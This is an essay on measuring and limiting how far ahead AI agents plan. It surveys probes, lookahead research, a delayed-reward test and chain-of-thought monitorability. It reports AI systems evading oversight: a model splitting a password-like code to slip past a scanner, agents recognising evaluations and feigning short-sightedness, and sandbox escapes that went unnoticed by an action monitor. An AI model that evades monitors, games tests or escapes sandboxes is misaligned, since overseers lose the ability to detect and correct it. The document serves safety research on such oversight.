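The larger delay comes before anyone decides to intervene. The July agents exchanged messages for days, and a faster halt would have helped only once somebody noticed and knew which jobs were involved. OpenAI began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions after its problems with the long-running model, which in one case had split a password-like code in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but together they served a purpose the user would not have approved.

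The new monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The first version interrupted too often, so OpenAI has been adjusting it. A monitor like this can let harmless runs continue longer than a fixed cap would, but a fixed cap still works when the monitor misses something.

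### What short-sightedness costs

Limiting how far ahead an agent looks can make it much worse at long tasks. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The database always contained a path to the answer, so the agents couldn't fail for lack of information. The researchers also included trap links, which looked best at the first step but led away from the answer.

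| Method | Falls into the trap at the first step | Recovers after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep several partial paths, scored the same way | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the team's own method, simulates paths three steps ahead, has a language model compare whole paths, and uses the results to score the first action. The agent takes that action and plans again, so the three-step window moves forward with each action. On the hardest set of questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with step-by-step choices to 71.8% with FLARE.

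The first step mattered most. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to begin correctly, and all failed when forced into the trap. Comparing more paths didn't help at the first step, because the scores still didn't account for what came later.

Looking further ahead reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. The paper proves that for a task of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead can lose at least

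R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

compared with the best plan, where R is the largest reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In the proof, two paths look identical for k steps, and the better one gives its reward on the next. In a task of 100 steps, the agent can miss 24 such rewards if it looks three steps ahead and 9 if it looks nine ahead. This is a worst case, and many tasks give useful signals earlier.

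The models in these tests, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may differ. In a further test on simulated household tasks, step-by-step choices succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%, but a model that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Training can apparently supply much of the same foresight, so removing the outer search would reduce such a model's ability less.

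Capping the length of a run has a different drawback, which depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* analyses more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models and finds that small errors compound, and that planning and memory failures become more common as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If the agent instead stops every 20 steps so that a person can check the work, it can repeat any block that contains a mistake. Each block succeeds 82% of the time, so the agent finishes after about six blocks on average. The cap makes the agent more reliable, but it requires about six checks by someone who can recognise the mistakes.

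## Checking how far ahead a trained network plans

Nobody can read a trained network's planning horizon the way an operator can read a cap on actions or time in the program that enforces it. Developers who train an agent on rewards that stop after ten steps know which behaviour scored well in training, but they still have to find out whether the finished agent ignores rewards beyond step ten.

### Why a short training horizon may not carry over

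Training optimises a network by searching for settings that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, points out that the resulting network may itself run an optimisation algorithm. An image classifier generally doesn't, although training has optimised it for accuracy. The paper calls the training process the **base optimizer** and a network that runs its own optimisation algorithm a **mesa-optimizer**. It warns that safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer.

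A short horizon in training could easily fail to transfer to deployment. Suppose a developer trains an agent on separate one-hour jobs, with nothing carried over between them. A network that counts rewards over an hour and one that counts them over a year would act the same way in every job and get the same score, so training can't select between them. If the deployed agent then keeps a bank account from one job to the next, the network that counts rewards over a year would start saving money for later jobs.

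Training does discourage a long horizon if some jobs let the agent give up 1 unit of reward for a benefit that arrives after the hour, and the developer gives no credit for that benefit. A network that accepts the offer then scores 1 less than a network that refuses. This works only for offers similar to those in training, and it fails if the network knows it is in training and refuses in order to gain more afterwards.

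Richard Ngo made a broader case against myopic training in 2020. One of the arguments is that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. If M(s, a) is an overseer's perfect approval for action *a* in state *s*, a developer can define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. For example, reading the documentation might have an approval of 5, and the best action at the next step an approval of 4. At γ = 0.9 the reward for reading is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. An agent with an unlimited horizon adds the discounted value of the next step, 3.6, and gets back to 5, the same number that a one-step agent trained on approval would use. Both agents rank every action the same way, so the number of steps in a training objective doesn't show how far-sighted the resulting behaviour is.

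Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic thinking. He still defended it, arguing that a small mistake in a long-term reward can make a catastrophe the best plan, whereas a small mistake in approval probably won't. For example, an agent in a well-known boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that approval can train a capable agent only if the overseer considers distant consequences, and that such approval could also favour gaining power. Alex Turner thought a dangerous plan would need too many separate approvals. Ngo didn't consider them separate, since the overseer judges every action by the same expected result.

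Shah's defence is convincing when overseers understand what they approve, and MONA's experiments support it. But it is about the behaviour that training rewards, so a developer who relies on it still has to check how far ahead the trained network plans.

### Whether far-sighted ability brings far-sighted goals

Some researchers expect the check to fail for any sufficiently capable agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks powerful reasoning and long-term reasoning are so deeply connected that a simple change to the training method won't separate them. People who share this view ask how a myopic optimiser could solve a problem that requires long-term planning, and they suspect that only toy objectives are truly myopic.

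The argument strongly supports the claim that some agents must be able to predict far ahead, since an agent that designs a power station has to predict what happens to the station over decades. It gives less support to the claim that such agents have long-term goals, because an agent can predict a distant result without counting it as a reward. A weather model predicts next week's storm without preferring any outcome, and a predictor can simulate a far-sighted person's plans without having goals of its own.

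The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more moderate claim in a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He argues that training a model on long episodes makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, and that training on short episodes does the same when it is meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's far-sighted approval might be an example of the second kind of training. If he is right, developers have most reason to doubt that an agent's planning horizon is short when the agent also needs to be good at long tasks.

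### How researchers detect planning inside a network

A **probe** is a small model trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For example, it might predict the move a chess network will make two turns from now. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, although the task requires no planning.

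Researchers therefore also use **interventions**, in which they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies both methods to rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", a language model might end the second with "night". The procedure has two parts:

1. Train probes to predict the coming rhyme from different places in the network. A place where the prediction works much better than elsewhere contains a "planning-compatible" representation.
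2. Replace the activity at that place with activity from a run that was heading for a different rhyme. If the line now tends to end on the other rhyme, the network was using the information there.

Hanna and Ameisen also require the representation to shape the words that lead up to the planned one. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next even without the representation, so by this standard it hasn't planned to write "Austin".

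### Planning that networks have learned

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent whose designers had given it neither a planner nor a world model. They used probes to find its plans, followed how the plans formed, and showed by intervention that the plans affected its moves. The method it had learned resembled a search that works from the starting position and the goal at the same time. During training, the plans appeared as the agent began to benefit from extra computation when choosing a move. It is easy to test for this benefit without looking inside the network, but a network could also benefit from extra computation for reasons other than planning.

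Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network that suggests Leela's moves, with no search code running. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play and altered the network's activity at one square at a time. Altering it at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the present move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

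Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

The best-known finding for language models comes from Anthropic in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

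Hanna and Ameisen looked for a simpler case in five Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". On examples that needed "an", the largest model was right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely. Making them five times as active greatly improved the answers to examples the models had got wrong. Both interventions had an effect mainly on examples that needed "an", the rarer word, which a model has to write in place of its usual "a".

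The models planned less in couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often chose a rhyme in advance, but they seldom adjusted the earlier words to suit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering those models' activity towards another rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen also elicited some planning in prose by steering. A model may therefore be able to work backwards from a goal but rarely do so unless something prompts it, in which case its ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what it could do.

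### How deep the planning goes

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured planning depth on a task that has no shortcuts. The model receives a network of points in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre, along with the end point of one branch. It must output only the first point on that branch. Since all branches look alike near the centre, it has to trace the whole path internally. With five branches, guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

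| Model and training | Greatest depth solved above chance |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one depth at a time | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples but not fine-tuned | 7 |
| Best models fine-tuned on depth 5, then tested on greater depths | 8 |
| Models allowed to write out their reasoning | 20, the most anyone tried |

Xu and colleagues take this as some support for monitoring what models write, because a model that can plan only a few steps silently has to write down longer plans.

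But the results also show that it is unsafe to treat such a number as an upper limit. Language models trained on problems of depth five could solve some problems of depth eight, even though models trained directly on depth eight never did better than guessing. A tester who tried only direct training would have put the limit at five. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which small networks reached at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

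Probes and interventions can both miss planning, because a probe can fail to detect information stored in an unexpected form and an intervention covers only the places and situations that researchers try. Cruz's results show how much the situation matters. A language model also makes a separate pass through its network for every word it writes, so it can continue a plan from one word to the next, beyond the depth of any single pass.

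A network can also plan ahead without its behaviour showing it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" chess puzzles, which Leela's network seems to solve partway through its computation before settling on a wrong move. The look-ahead still works, but other learned preferences override it. A test that checked only the final moves would miss the look-ahead.

A more basic problem for someone setting a horizon limit is that these studies measure something like search depth, and three planning steps can cover three words or three years. A network can also optimise for distant rewards without looking ahead at all, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network does. To find out which rewards influence a choice, an engineer has to vary the rewards and see whether the choice changes.

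### A test with delayed rewards

The engineer can offer the agent a preparation that costs something now and brings a benefit later, and vary the delay. For a coding agent that earns 1 for each bug it fixes, the preparation might be a scan that takes one turn and fixes two extra bugs after *n* turns. The test works as follows:

1. Write down the intended horizon, and whether it is a rolling window, a fixed end date or a discount factor.
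2. Choose a preparation whose only attraction is the later benefit. An agent trained with MONA may accept because overseers approved of similar actions, so the preparation should be one that they had no reason to approve.
3. Let the agent see the benefit arrive a few times at short delays, so that it has reason to believe the offer.
4. Offer the preparation in the course of ordinary work, with delays of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and more steps in random order, many times each.
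5. Mix in placebos, which cost the same and which the agent knows will bring no benefit. These show how often it accepts out of habit or by mistake.
6. Find the longest delay at which the agent accepts clearly more often than it accepts placebos, then test the delays between that one and the next.
7. Repeat with larger benefits and at different points in the run.

If the agent accepts 3% of placebos and 30% of offers whose reward arrives after 16 steps, it doesn't have the ten-step horizon its developers intended. Averaging the acceptance rate over all delays would hide this.

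Larger benefits help to identify the kind of limit the agent has learned. This table gives the longest delay on the doubling scale that a consistent agent would accept, if the preparation costs 1:

| Benefit | Ten-step window | Discounting at γ = 0.9 | Discounting at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 100 | 8 | 32 | 256 |

A ten-step window and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 both give an effective horizon of ten steps, but only the discounting agent would wait longer for a larger benefit. A test with small benefits would therefore underestimate how far ahead that agent would prepare to gain a great deal of power.

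Repeating the test later in the run shows whether the agent has a fixed end date or a rolling window. If the end date is step 20, the agent should accept delays of up to 15 steps at step 5, but only up to 5 steps at step 15. With a rolling window, the longest delay it accepts shouldn't change. A fixed end date only works if the agent knows the current time, so the engineer should also test the agent with a wrong clock.

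The engineer can compare the resulting horizon with the break-even point for gaining power. The benefits offered should include things that would give the agent power, such as simulated passwords or computing time, because a network may not treat all rewards alike. If the agent refuses all 300 offers at some long delay, its acceptance rate for offers of that kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but this is weak evidence about how it would respond to other kinds of offers.

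### Hidden incentives to change later inputs

An agent can also influence its future rewards by changing the situations it will meet. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, considers an article recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The system could learn what its users like, or change the users so that they are easier to predict. **Auto-induced distributional shift** is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The incentive to cause such a shift is **hidden** as long as the system doesn't act on it, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

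Krueger and colleagues propose simple tests of whether an agent looks beyond its immediate reward. In one, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own later self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises its reward at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, so if it learns to, something in the training has rewarded it for influencing the future. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the tests. So did agents trained with meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the agent learns.

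The development process around training can have a longer horizon than the training itself. Suppose a company trains 20 recommendation systems on immediate clicks, runs each for a month with its own group of users, and keeps the one with the most clicks. Each system was trained only to get the next click, but the company may select the one that changed its users in ways that produced the most clicks over the month. An engineer therefore has to test the result of the whole development process, including how the company chooses which version to release.

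Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps swapping the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefits from the inputs it has changed. The methods that had failed the test passed it once swapping was added. Swapping may work less well for agents that reason about copies of themselves, like the agent in the earlier example that declined to press the button.

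### Passing without being short-sighted

An agent can refuse every long-delay offer and still have a long horizon:

| Why the agent refuses | How to check |
|---|---|
| It doesn't understand the offer | Ask it separately to predict when the benefit will arrive and how large it will be |
| It expects the run to end before the benefit arrives | Use runs that it knows will continue, and let it see some benefits arrive |
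| It doesn't value this benefit | Try money, computing time, finished work and continued operation |
| Its training included this test | Write new offers that developers never use in training |
| A strong habit overrides its planning | Vary the task, and look for planning inside the network |
| It recognises the test | Hide the offers in real work, and compare them with openly announced tests |

Agents that recognise the test are the hardest to check, because those with the longest horizons have the most to gain by pretending to be short-sighted. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is far-sighted, and that short-sighted agents always pass the test while far-sighted ones pass only if they recognise it. If far-sighted agents recognise the test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the engineer's estimate only to 18%. If they recognise it 10% of the time, a pass lowers the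 estimate to 2.4%.

For current models, the higher figure may be closer. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but a pass is then hard to interpret. An acceptance at a long delay is more informative, since an agent trying to seem short-sighted would have refused.

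### Reading what the model writes

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can look for a plan that pays off later. This works only while models need to write their plans down, and recent evidence suggests that this need is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

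These minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, so they don't measure how far ahead a model plans. But deciding whether to gather resources may need very little reasoning, since the earlier comparison between direct work and a detour takes a few lines of arithmetic. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning can probably manage that, so the absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the model has no simple plan. The result also suggests that Xu and colleagues' limit of seven steps is out of date, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

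Models have also become better at controlling what they write. OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled with this, but in AISI's newer tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to. They still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave out content without being told to.

A monitor that sees only actions does even worse on short, simple plans. AISI told models, including a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, to escape from simulated sandboxes under such a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed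 the most complex actions, which is encouraging for detecting long preparations, because they often need many visible steps.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training, or that have certain design changes, also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The study calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well monitors work, but predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues set out how oversight might weaken. By December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found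 that some of this was happening faster than they had expected.

Anthropic is responding by putting more work into monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy these monitors.

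Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on a newer tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. An engineer could run a tool like this during the delayed-reward test. If it shows that an agent represented both the later benefit and the possibility of a test while refusing an offer, the refusal shouldn't count as a pass. If the tool finds neither, the agent may still have considered them in a form the tool can't read.
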